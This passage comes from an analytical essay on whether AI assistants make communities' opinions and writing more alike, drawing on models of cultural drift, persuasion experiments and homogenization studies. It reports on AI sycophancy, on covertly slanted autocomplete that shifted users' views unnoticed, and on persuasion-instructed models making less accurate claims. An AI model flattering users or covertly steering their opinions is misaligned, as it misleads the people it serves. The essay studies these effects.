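
This objection is important for claims about creativity but less so for claims about differences between communities, because the assistant can erode those differences without repeating itself. Suppose it compared time to a river in half its answers and to a thief in the other half, whoever asked. Two communities open to its influence would both drift towards the same half-and-half mixture, even if one started with only rivers and the other with only thieves. This erosion depends on whether the assistant gives different users the same mixture, and neither study varied the user.

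When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Communities that phrase their questions differently may therefore get somewhat different answers, though probably from much the same set of ideas.

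### Several assistants instead of one

People can choose between competing assistants, but this preserves differences only if the assistants disagree and different communities choose different ones. Suppose one assistant presents 11111 and another presents 11122. If A uses only the first, B uses only the second, and A and B have no contact, A ends at 11111 and B at 11122. They used to differ on four features and now differ on two, and the remaining differences come from the assistants instead of the communities' own traditions.

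If members of both communities divide their questions equally between the assistants, everyone settles on a 1 for the first three features. The last two keep changing because each assistant undoes the other's influence. Individuals still differ on those two features, but both communities contain the same mixture.

A similarity score of 0.8 between models does not mean that their messages share 80 percent of their traits, since even answers with different ideas often score about 0.7. Another measurement by Jiang and colleagues better shows how interchangeable models are. They pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a question and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models. If the models' answers had been completely distinct, all 50 would have come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the answers had been randomly mixed, the 50 would have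 come from about 22 models. The models' answers therefore overlap a good deal but keep recognisable differences.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use similar training data or train their models partly on text generated by other models. In either case, a new competitor's model might add less variety than one would expect from a separate company.

### Open-ended questions and contested opinions

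Similar answers to open-ended questions are not the same as similar positions on contested ones. An essay for a carbon tax and an essay against it could get a high similarity score because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary, while two essays on the same side could score lower if they used different examples. To find out whether an assistant presents the same opinion to everyone, researchers have to classify the side each answer takes.

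Few of the questions Jiang and colleagues collected were likely to produce a political or religious opinion. About 58 percent asked for creative writing and 23 percent for analysis or interpretation (a question could count as both), and all were in English. The study is good evidence that many people get similar slogans and metaphors, but it provides little evidence about the answers they get on abortion or immigration.

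The evidence on opinions is less precise but supports the same conclusion. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies in which models mostly reflected mainstream opinions and the cultural assumptions of rich Western countries. Yu and colleagues likewise found a single viewpoint in simulated survey answers, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found a shared slant in edited posts.

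A shared leaning is weaker than the fixed message in the simulations, because two models can both lean towards an opinion without always stating it. The mixture example shows why this may not matter much. If every community hears a view in 70 percent of answers, the view has the same advantage everywhere, and the other 30 percent do nothing to keep communities distinct.

### Answers that differ by language or group

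An assistant might still give different opinions to different communities, especially if they speak different languages. Sourati and colleagues report that researchers can get a wider range of views from a model by translating the question or telling it to answer as a member of a particular group. But the answers often fail to match the spread of opinion in that group. Some studies found that the answers captured only the group's average opinion, and others found that the answers repeated outsiders' stereotypes of the group.

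If an assistant gave each community its own average opinion and everyone adopted it, the communities would stay as far apart as before but lose their internal disagreements. Suppose opinions in one community range from 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those in another from 0.7 to 0.9. Everyone in the first would end at 0.2 and everyone in the second at 0.8. If the assistant instead gave stereotypes of each community's opinion, say 0.1 and 0.9, the gap would grow from 0.6 to 0.8.

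Language is also a poor guide to who belongs to which community. Many communities with very different opinions speak English, Spanish or Arabic, and an assistant that gave one message per language would tend to make communities that share a language more alike. Differences between language groups would survive only where the messages differed. Jiang and colleagues fear that Western metaphors such as the river will crowd out other traditions, according to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*. This could happen in translation too.

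### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with views the user has expressed. It can occur without information about the user's community, because a question such as "Isn't it obvious that this tax is unfair?" reveals the user's opinion. A perfectly sycophantic assistant would correspond to the copy in the third row of the first table.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested how sycophantic answers affect people's certainty. The experiment compared decisions people made with and without a chatbot, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Some people got the ordinary chatbot, and others got one with instructions that made it more sycophantic.

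| Change from using the chatbot, in standard deviations | Ordinary version | More sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Error on objective tasks | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty on objective tasks | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty on subjective tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The extra sycophancy made a clear difference only to certainty on subjective tasks, which have no correct answer and so most resemble questions of opinion. These effects are small. If certainty follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.13 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and an increase of 0.20 moves them to about the 58th.

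Nearly two thirds of the increase also occurred with the ordinary version. That could mean ordinary assistants are already sycophantic, but people may feel surer after getting any advice. On objective tasks they had some reason to feel surer, since their errors fell. People can also become more certain of an opinion they got from the assistant, so greater certainty doesn't prove that the assistant was repeating their own views to them.

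More extreme opinions would be more direct evidence that communities are moving apart. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported that people's opinions did become more extreme. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites this study, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites it as evidence that sycophantic models make people more confident.

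Axelrod's model cannot represent either effect, because people in it hold every trait with the same strength and its nominal traits have no extremes. The equation for edited posts can represent certainty as stubbornness, and more stubborn communities end up further apart. The small changes in the experiment don't translate into values of stubbornness, but they would tend to leave communities further apart if people became surer of the opinions they started with.

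### Partial agreement

Real assistants are unlikely either to ignore users' opinions completely or to repeat them exactly. On a numerical scale, a simple way to describe the cases in between is

answer = ν + w · (x − ν)

where x is the user's opinion, ν is the answer the assistant would give if it knew nothing about the user, and w is the weight that it gives to the user's opinion. If w is 0, everyone gets the same answer. If w is 1, users get their own opinions back, and if w is above 1, they get exaggerated versions of them.

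Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured this kind of weight in eight small open models. In each of 73,080 exchanges, a model stated how strongly it believed a claim, read another agent's opinion, and then gave a revised opinion. The weight varied with how the other agent worded its message. Models sometimes moved to a position more extreme than either opinion, and sometimes moved away from the other agent's opinion, which corresponds to a negative weight. The opinions came from other agents instead of human users, and the models were much smaller than those behind popular assistants, so the experiment shows that these responses can occur, but not how common they are in everyday use.

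The next table shows how different weights would change the opinions of two communities that start at 0.2 and 0.8 and have no contact with each other. In these calculations, ν is 0.5, people move a tenth of the way towards each answer, and nothing pulls them back to their original opinions.

| Weight on the user's opinion (w) | Gap after 20 consultations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 |
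| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 |

Sycophancy therefore slows erosion without stopping it, unless the assistant agrees with users completely. At a weight of 0.9, most of each answer comes from the user's own opinion, but the gap still halves after 69 consultations. Communities move apart only if the assistant exaggerates users' opinions, but even a slight exaggeration is enough. Evidence that an assistant is sycophantic doesn't show whether communities will converge or move apart, because weights of 0.9 and 1.1 would both look like strong agreement but have opposite effects in the long run.

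In Axelrod's own model, partial sycophancy can help the common message spread. If people consult the assistant in one of every ten interactions, but it returns a trait they already hold in 19 of every 20 consultations, then only one interaction in 200 exposes them to a trait they don't hold. The assistant therefore acts almost exactly like a source that people consult once in 200 interactions. González-Avella and colleagues found that a source this weak made everyone adopt its message, while one consulted once in ten interactions did not. This result applies only to a population that would have become uniform without a source, and it assumes that the assistant agrees at random.

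Sycophancy may instead be strongest on the subjects people care about most. If an assistant always agreed with users about religion but gave everyone the same answers about everything else, religion would be like the feature nobody asked about in the earlier example. Communities would then keep their religious differences only if they had no contact with each other.

### What developers tell their models to do

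OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version dates from October 29, 2026, when OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

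Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the same update includes guidance on using past chats and memories. Memory could make an assistant more sycophantic, because the assistant may know a user's politics before the user asks anything. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the guidance as telling models to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it. In principle, an assistant could then use examples that suit a religious user while giving everyone the same account of a religious dispute. To check whether it does, researchers could ask the same contested questions from accounts with different histories and compare the answers.

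OpenAI has a test that does something similar within a single question. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes about 500 test questions, with five versions of each topic that differ in political slant. According to another copy of that report, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to repeat and amplify users' emotional political language less, among other behaviours, which amounts to trying to bring w closer to 0 in the equation.

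The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published a year before the current version also prohibited content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but not tailor them to him. This rule discourages the model from giving different communities different political messages.

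Following OpenAI's Spec more closely would therefore make its models' answers depend less on who is asking, and so bring them closer to the common message assumed in the argument for erosion. The company says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so sycophancy may persist.

Objectivity does not prevent this kind of erosion. Suppose everyone in A opposes a policy, everyone in B supports it, and every answer presents both sides equally well. If people sometimes adopt one of the two sides at random, both communities end up about evenly split. The gap also narrows if people move towards the middle of a scale, as they do in the equation for edited posts when the neutral point is 0.5. The assistant leaves the difference intact only if people read both sides and keep their original opinion.

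People may also disagree about which answers are objective. OpenAI compared people's judgments of model responses with rankings based on its Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on the principle of objectivity, but political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered. Some communities may regard the default answer as an outsider's opinion, even if it seems balanced to OpenAI.

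The default also leaves room for assistants with openly different views. OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own standing instructions to ChatGPT, but developers who build on its models can ask for a particular perspective. A church or a political party could offer its members an assistant that takes its side. Axelrod's model predicts that members who used only that assistant would come to agree more with each other while staying distinct from everyone else.

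## Do users adopt the assistant's opinions, and for how long?

A common message can erode differences between communities only if people adopt it. Axelrod's rule assumes that people copy whole traits, that the copies last, and that influence depends on how much people already have in common. Experiments on persuasion by AI test each of these assumptions, although few were designed with his model in mind.

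### Writing with a slanted assistant

An assistant can change opinions without openly arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the suggestions present social media as either good or bad. The assistant's side affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

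In early trials, when a writer argued strongly against the view the assistant was meant to promote, the model's suggestions supported the writer's view instead. To prevent this, Jakesch and colleagues inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary writing assistant would probably promote one view less consistently, and be closer to the partly sycophantic assistants in the previous section. Jakesch and colleagues also picked a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views.

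Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested more divisive topics in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, and GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of the tests. In the other, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 suggested phrases that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic.

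People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 percent of the scale's range. The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand, which confirmed that individuals had changed their opinions. In the first experiment, the shift occurred even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing shifted opinions less.

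Few people noticed the bias. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, some people were warned about the bias beforehand and others were told afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their opinions. A community that wants to keep its opinions therefore can't rely on its members to notice bias or on warnings to protect them.

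The researchers did not test whether these shifts last. One explanation Williams-Ceci offers is that people adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have just written. If so, the shift might not last after they forget the essay.

### Arguing with an assistant

Much larger experiments have tested models that openly try to persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports shifts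 of about 10 points in similar experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

An average of 9.4 points would fit Axelrod's rule if about one person in eleven swung from one end of the scale to the other while everyone else stayed put. It would equally fit a rule in which everybody compromises a little. Studies that count people who change sides help to separate the two:

- In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48 percent of people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. After talking to human persuaders, between 24 and 34 percent did.
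- DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with people who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. After three rounds, 34 percent had dropped the misconception entirely or chosen the opposite view.
- Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees of state residents by 20 percentage points. A campaign video raised it by 13.5 points, but the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words.

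Some people would have answered differently the second time anyway, and a small shift can move a person across the midpoint of a scale. Even so, people seem to switch sides often enough right after a conversation that it is not absurd to describe them as copying a whole trait.

A model's persuasiveness depends mostly on how many factual claims it makes. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and that telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The instruction also made the strongest models less accurate. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

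When the AI in the 2026 experiments was limited to messages as short and slow as those of champion debaters, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it lost its entire advantage over debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments, even when the researchers trained models on people's demographic details and political views. A source that gives every community the same message is therefore almost as persuasive as one that tailors its message to each user.

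All these models were instructed to persuade, which everyday assistants normally aren't. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, got a very different result from a chatbot that took a side in a civil conversation. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue that mattered to them and write down their position. The chatbot then posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and agreed or disagreed with them. Participants' feelings about the parties changed, but their positions on the issue did not measurably move in either direction.

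The choice of issue may explain much of the contrast. In most persuasion experiments the researchers choose the issue, and many participants have probably given it little thought. Kim and colleagues let participants choose, and nobody changed their opinion. The issues that set a community apart, such as religion or the family, are likely to be ones its members would choose, so the large effects in other experiments may overstate how much their opinions on those issues would change.

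### How much remains later

Copied traits in Axelrod's model do not fade, but most of an AI's effect on people's opinions does. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 experiments again after five to ten months. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

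Behaviour showed the same pattern. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable immediate effects on what people do as well as what they say. In one of its experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI led people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

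Shorter studies disagree about whether the effects last. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think. Their warmth towards Republicans rose by 0.46 standard deviations, but only about 0.15 remained after a week. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no fading over two weeks. In one condition, a chatbot argued for stricter moral judgements, and participants' average rating of an act's immorality rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up. That study was small, and those ratings started far below the control group's 5.4, so part of the rise could be regression to the mean.

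| Study | What changed | Follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | About a third |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
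| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 5–10 months | 14% |

The last two rows do not fit a steady rate of decay. If 40 percent of a change survived each month, about 1 percent would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of a change disappears within weeks while a small remainder lasts much longer.

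About one persuaded person in seven may keep the new opinion while the rest return to their old one. Axelrod's rule would then still apply, but people would adopt opinions much less often, so erosion would be slower but just as complete. Alternatively, everyone may keep a seventh of the change, as in the equation for edited posts, and erosion would stop partway. Averages can't distinguish these cases, but individual answers at the follow-up could, because in the first case most people would be back where they began and a few would have moved a long way.

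### Do small effects add up?

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that fears about AI's effect on public opinion will probably prove exaggerated. They expect most people to keep following little political news even when AI is everywhere, and they expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes how people understand politics. They think it would remain difficult to change many people's opinions lastingly. They are more worried that AI helps groups with few resources produce content and monitor people, and that governments that control its development could build their preferred narratives into it.

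The sceptics' strongest argument concerns exposure. If one in twenty members of a community shift by 9 points, the community's average moves by less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results, since it is unclear whether people would sustain long, fact-filled political conversations without being paid. When the large persuasion studies first appeared, Scientific American reported the view of David Rand, a senior researcher on them, that the findings cut against the belief that political minds are extremely hard to change. In the later follow-up, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained, which brings the evidence much closer to the sceptics' view.

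The point about exposure is weaker for a general assistant than for political news, because someone who never reads about politics may still ask for help with a school essay, a letter to a landlord or a eulogy. The writing experiments suggest that such help can pass on the assistant's opinions.

A common reply to sceptics is that small effects add up. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, a study of bias in language, argues that a small systematic bias matters once a model repeats it in billions of daily interactions. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the writing experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result of an election.

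This reply works for elections, but reaching more people doesn't move each person's opinion further. If every member of a community moves two points, its average moves two points, whether it has a thousand members or a hundred million. The effects can remove the difference between two communities only if they accumulate within each person.

There is little direct evidence that users adopt an assistant's opinions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. Across 300 rounds, they switched about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. The study reports that their own judgements became more biased as a result. But few people have a tradition to defend on such judgements,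 so the result may not carry over to the opinions that distinguish communities. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations that 770 Italian adults had with AI in four waves, should allow better tests with social and political questions.

A rough calculation shows what accumulation would require. Suppose each consultation closes a share k of the gap between a person's current opinion and the assistant's. Between consultations, the person drifts back, so that only a share r of the total movement from their original opinion is left by the next one. In the long run, their movement just before each consultation settles at this share of the original gap:

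rk / (1 − r(1 − k))

The table assumes that 40 percent of any movement would survive a month without consultations, as in the 2025 follow-up.

| Consultations on the same subject | Each closes 10% of the gap | Each closes 1% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 6% | 0.7% |
| Once a week | 30% | 4% |
| Every day | 76% | 24% |

Conversations whose effect nearly disappears when they happen once a month can therefore move a daily user three-quarters of the way to the assistant's opinion. The 10 percent column is realistic for a model that tries to persuade, because a 9.4-point shift closes at least 9.4 percent of a gap that can't exceed 100 points. Nobody knows the figure for an assistant that only slightly favors an opinion while helping with something else.

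The calculation also assumes that the hundredth consultation is as effective as the first. This overstates the effect, since people will have heard most of the arguments by then, and few return to the same contested subject every day. But the formula also understates the effect by assuming that every change fades completely, when a small part survived for months in the longest follow-up. So the sceptics are probably right about occasional political conversations, but their argument does not cover a source that people use daily and that always leans the same way.

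### Does influence fall with distance?

Homophily decides whether a community can be immune. The most direct test is by Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*. They recruited 199 people in the Netherlands through Facebook and showed them short posts for or against development aid and tax deals with multinationals. People marked their own opinion on a sliding scale before and after, and also where they thought the post stood. The researchers then fitted this equation to 311 responses:

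movement towards the post = α · d · (1 − γ · d)

Here d is the distance between the person's opinion and the post's, as a share of the whole scale, and α is how persuasive the post is. The number γ describes how quickly people discount a source as its opinion gets further from their own. If γ is zero, they don't discount it at all. If γ is above 1, influence reaches zero at a distance of 1/γ, and beyond that people move away from the source.

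The estimates were about 0.21 for α and 1.24 for γ, which give these predictions:

| Distance from the post (% of the scale) | Predicted movement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 towards it |
| 40 | 4.2 towards it |
| 60 | 3.2 towards it |
| 80 | 0.1 towards it |
| 100 | 5.0 away from it |

Influence falls with distance and reaches zero at about 80 percent of the scale. But people moved furthest in response to posts at a moderate distance, because a post close to their own opinion left them little room to move. By these estimates, an assistant in the middle of the scale would influence everybody, and only one near an extreme could fail to influence some people or push their opinions further from its own.

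These numbers are uncertain, and the evidence that anyone moved away was weak. A second study, in which 272 people read posts written by earlier participants, found no more change than in a control group. When 62 of the original participants answered again a week later, their opinions had moved at least as far as before, and the estimated zero point was at 73 percent, but the group was small. When Keijzer, Mäs and Flache put their first estimates into a simulation of 50 people with random opinions, hearing from a wider range of people brought opinions closer together, because too few people were far enough apart to repel each other.

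It also mattered how similar the values in an argument were to the reader's own. People on the right moved away from a post's position when it appealed to fairness and avoiding harm, values that tend to persuade the left, but towards the same position when the post appealed to loyalty, authority and purity. This difference had largely disappeared a week later.

Experiments that change what people believe about the assistant itself come closer to testing overlap across all features than measures of distance on a single issue do. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was trained on sources skewed towards the other party. The strongest version, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, cut persuasion by 28 percent and lowered the share of people who reversed their view from 34 to 22 percent. People wrote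 more and argued back more, but most of the influence remained, even among the strongest partisans.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate with a chatbot called either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o and always argued against the participant's opinion. Before the conversation, people had less trust in the good intentions of the Chinese version, but it persuaded them just as well as the American one.

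Liu and colleagues also measured collective narcissism, a defensive belief in the greatness of one's own nation. People who scored high on it changed their opinions less, whichever chatbot they talked to. That looks more like the stubbornness in the equation for edited posts than like homophily, which would make people resist a foreign chatbot more than a domestic one.

If Axelrod's rule held exactly, a source that seemed to have half as much in common with people would persuade them half as often, and one that seemed to have nothing in common with them would never persuade them. In these experiments, linking an assistant to a hostile party reduced its influence by about a quarter, and linking it to a rival country did not measurably reduce it. Of the rules for broadcast sources, the one from Mazzitello and colleagues, under which no community is immune, fits these results best. However,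 the labels changed only what people believed about the source. The chatbots still argued in fluent English with facts that Americans would recognise, and no experiment here tested an assistant that reasons from a foreign religion or way of life.

A more basic gap is that these researchers paid people to interact, whereas in Axelrod's model overlap determines whether an interaction happens at all. Outside a study, someone who finds an assistant alien can close it. Participants who received DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning were 0.2 standard deviations less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Kim and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with conversations when the chatbot departed from what they expected of its party.

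Communities might therefore protect their opinions by avoiding an assistant rather than by resisting its arguments. This works only if members can do without it, since a person who needs the assistant for work will keep using it and reading its suggestions whatever they think of its politics. To measure this kind of homophily, researchers would have to let people choose between assistants with openly different outlooks, or use none, and track the participants for months.

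## Are communities becoming more alike?

The persuasion experiments track individuals, who can change their minds without making communities more alike. If one in ten members of every community moved the same distance in the same direction, the community averages would all shift equally and stay as far apart as before. To find out whether differences between communities are eroding, researchers have to compare the communities at least twice, using a measure that separates disagreement between communities from disagreement within them.

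### Splitting the variance

Suppose people mark their opinion on a question on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance is the average squared distance between their opinions and the overall average. If each person belongs to one community, it divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = within-community variance + between-community variance

The first part is the average squared distance between people and the average of their own community. The second is the average squared distance between the community averages and the overall average, with larger communities counting for more. This second part measures how much communities differ on the question, so erosion means a fall in the second part.

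In a hypothetical example, two communities of equal size have average opinions of 0.3 and 0.7, and the variance within each community is 0.02. The overall average is 0.5, which is 0.2 away from each community's average, so the variance between communities is 0.2² = 0.04. That is two thirds of the total variance of 0.06.

Now everyone moves 20 percent of the way towards 0.5. The averages become 0.34 and 0.66, and the between-community variance falls to 0.16² = 0.0256. But the members of each community have also moved closer to each other, so the within-community variance falls to 0.0128, and the between-community part is still two thirds of the total. Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that nothing had happened, although 36 percent of the between-community variance had gone. Other changes mislead in different ways:

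| Change | Within | Between | Between as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0200 | 0.0400 | 67% |
| Everyone moves 20% of the way to 0.5 | 0.0128 | 0.0256 | 67% |
| One community moves up by 0.04, the other down by 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.0256 | 56% |
| Everyone moves halfway to their own community's average | 0.0050 | 0.0400 | 89% |
| Half of each community moves to 0 and half to 1 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0% |

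When people move towards their own community's average, the between-community share of the variance rises to 89 percent, although the communities are no further apart. When each community splits evenly between two opposing opinions, the between-community variance is zero, as it would be if everybody agreed, even though the country is more divided than before. Studies therefore need to report the amounts of variance between and within communities as well as the shares. Counting separate cultures, as many simulations do, gives neither the amounts nor the shares.

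Research on AI and writing usually measures how similar pairs of texts are. An average over all pairs mixes differences within communities with differences between them, but comparing pairs from the same community with pairs from different communities separates the two. In the example, the average squared difference between two members of the same community is 0.04, twice the within-community variance. For two people from different communities it is 0.20, because the squared gap between the community averages adds 0.16. The communities grow more alike only if pairs from different communities converge more than pairs from the same community.

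### What people write with an assistant

The review by Sourati and colleagues groups its evidence of growing uniformity into language, perspective and reasoning. Some of the studies it cites examined people and others examined models, and few compared communities.

| What the researchers examined | What they measured | Did they compare communities? |
|---|---|---|
| People's texts before and after a model polished them | Style | By the authors' party, age and gender |
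| College admission essays written entirely by models | Style and content | No |
| GPT-3.5's answers to questionnaires on values and morals | The model's opinions | Only the model with people from various cultures |
| People writing with an opinionated assistant | People's opinions | No |
| People developing ideas with ChatGPT | How similar their ideas were | No |
| GPT-4o learning to classify vehicles | The model's reasoning | No |

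Only the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues measured people's opinions, and it did not compare communities. The one study in the table that compared groups of people measured style. Sourati and colleagues add that the field lacks long-term studies of how people's memory and reasoning change as they use AI.

The comparison of groups comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers. In most cases the polished texts varied less in complexity, with reported reductions in variance of 21 to 50 percent. In a separate test, the models polished texts by people whose traits the researchers knew. The researchers trained programs to guess an author's traits from the original texts, then ran them on the polished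 versions.

On 710 texts from the US Congress, the programs' average score for predicting party affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59 after polishing. A perfect score is 1 and random guessing gets 0.49, so polishing removed about two fifths of the programs' advantage over guessing. The programs mistook Republicans for Democrats more often than the reverse.

This probably overstates how similar the two parties' texts became. The programs were trained on the original texts, and a program trained on the polished ones might have found other differences between the parties. The meaning of the texts also hardly changed by the study's own measure. A speech against a bill usually still opposes it after a model polishes it, although Tsirtsis and colleagues found that such edits can slant an opinion.

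In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to 65 of them as they typed. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. On average, it supplied about half the text of the Indian essays and 42 percent of the American ones.

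The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The increase was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for pairs of Indian essays and 0.33 for pairs of American ones. Because all three kinds of pair became more similar, and cross-country pairs did so most, the suggestions seem to have reduced variation both within and between the countries. They also moved Indians' writing further towards unaided American writing than they moved Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing.

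Agarwal and colleagues then trained one set of programs to tell the two countries' essays apart when they were written without AI, and another set for the essays written with it. Accuracy was 90.6 percent without AI and 83.5 percent with it. On the emails alone, it fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, which is barely better than always guessing "Indian", since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. The researchers had included the email to bring out underlying values, such as attitudes to authority. But the model's most common suggestions for it were stock phrases such as "finds you well", and people who open an email the same way may still regard authority very differently.

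The essays contain only hints about preferences. Without suggestions, 13 of 24 Indians chose an Indian public figure, and 16 of 36 did so with suggestions. Nobody in India chose sushi as a favourite food without suggestions, but it appeared in three essays written with them. Agarwal and colleagues say that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions. The results of their main tests are also less certain than they look, because the tests treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent observations although only 118 people wrote the essays.

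The shift in how people described their own traditions may matter more, because it is a change in content as well as style. Indians writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those writing with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. But nobody tested whether the writers' own ideas of Diwali had changed, or how they would describe it the next time they wrote without AI.

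How people use the assistant also matters. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), first-language and second-language writers produced metaphors with different kinds of help. The metaphors became less varied in both groups when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed almost as varied as before when people supplied the ideas and AI only polished the wording.

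The second-language writers started out with more varied metaphors and lost this advantage when AI supplied the ideas. The paper describes this as a narrowing gap between the groups, but the gap is in how much the metaphors varied within each group, much like a difference between the internal variances of two communities. Two equally varied groups could still write quite different metaphors, so the result is not direct evidence that the groups became more alike.

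### What people post

Changes in public writing since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could show effects that short experiments miss. Sourati and colleagues examined almost 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. After the release, the variance in writing complexity fell in all three sources. In the stories and abstracts, the amount of text that looked machine-written also helped predict later changes in variance. But the researchers treated each source as a single population, so the variance could have fallen because differences shrank between communities, within them, or both.

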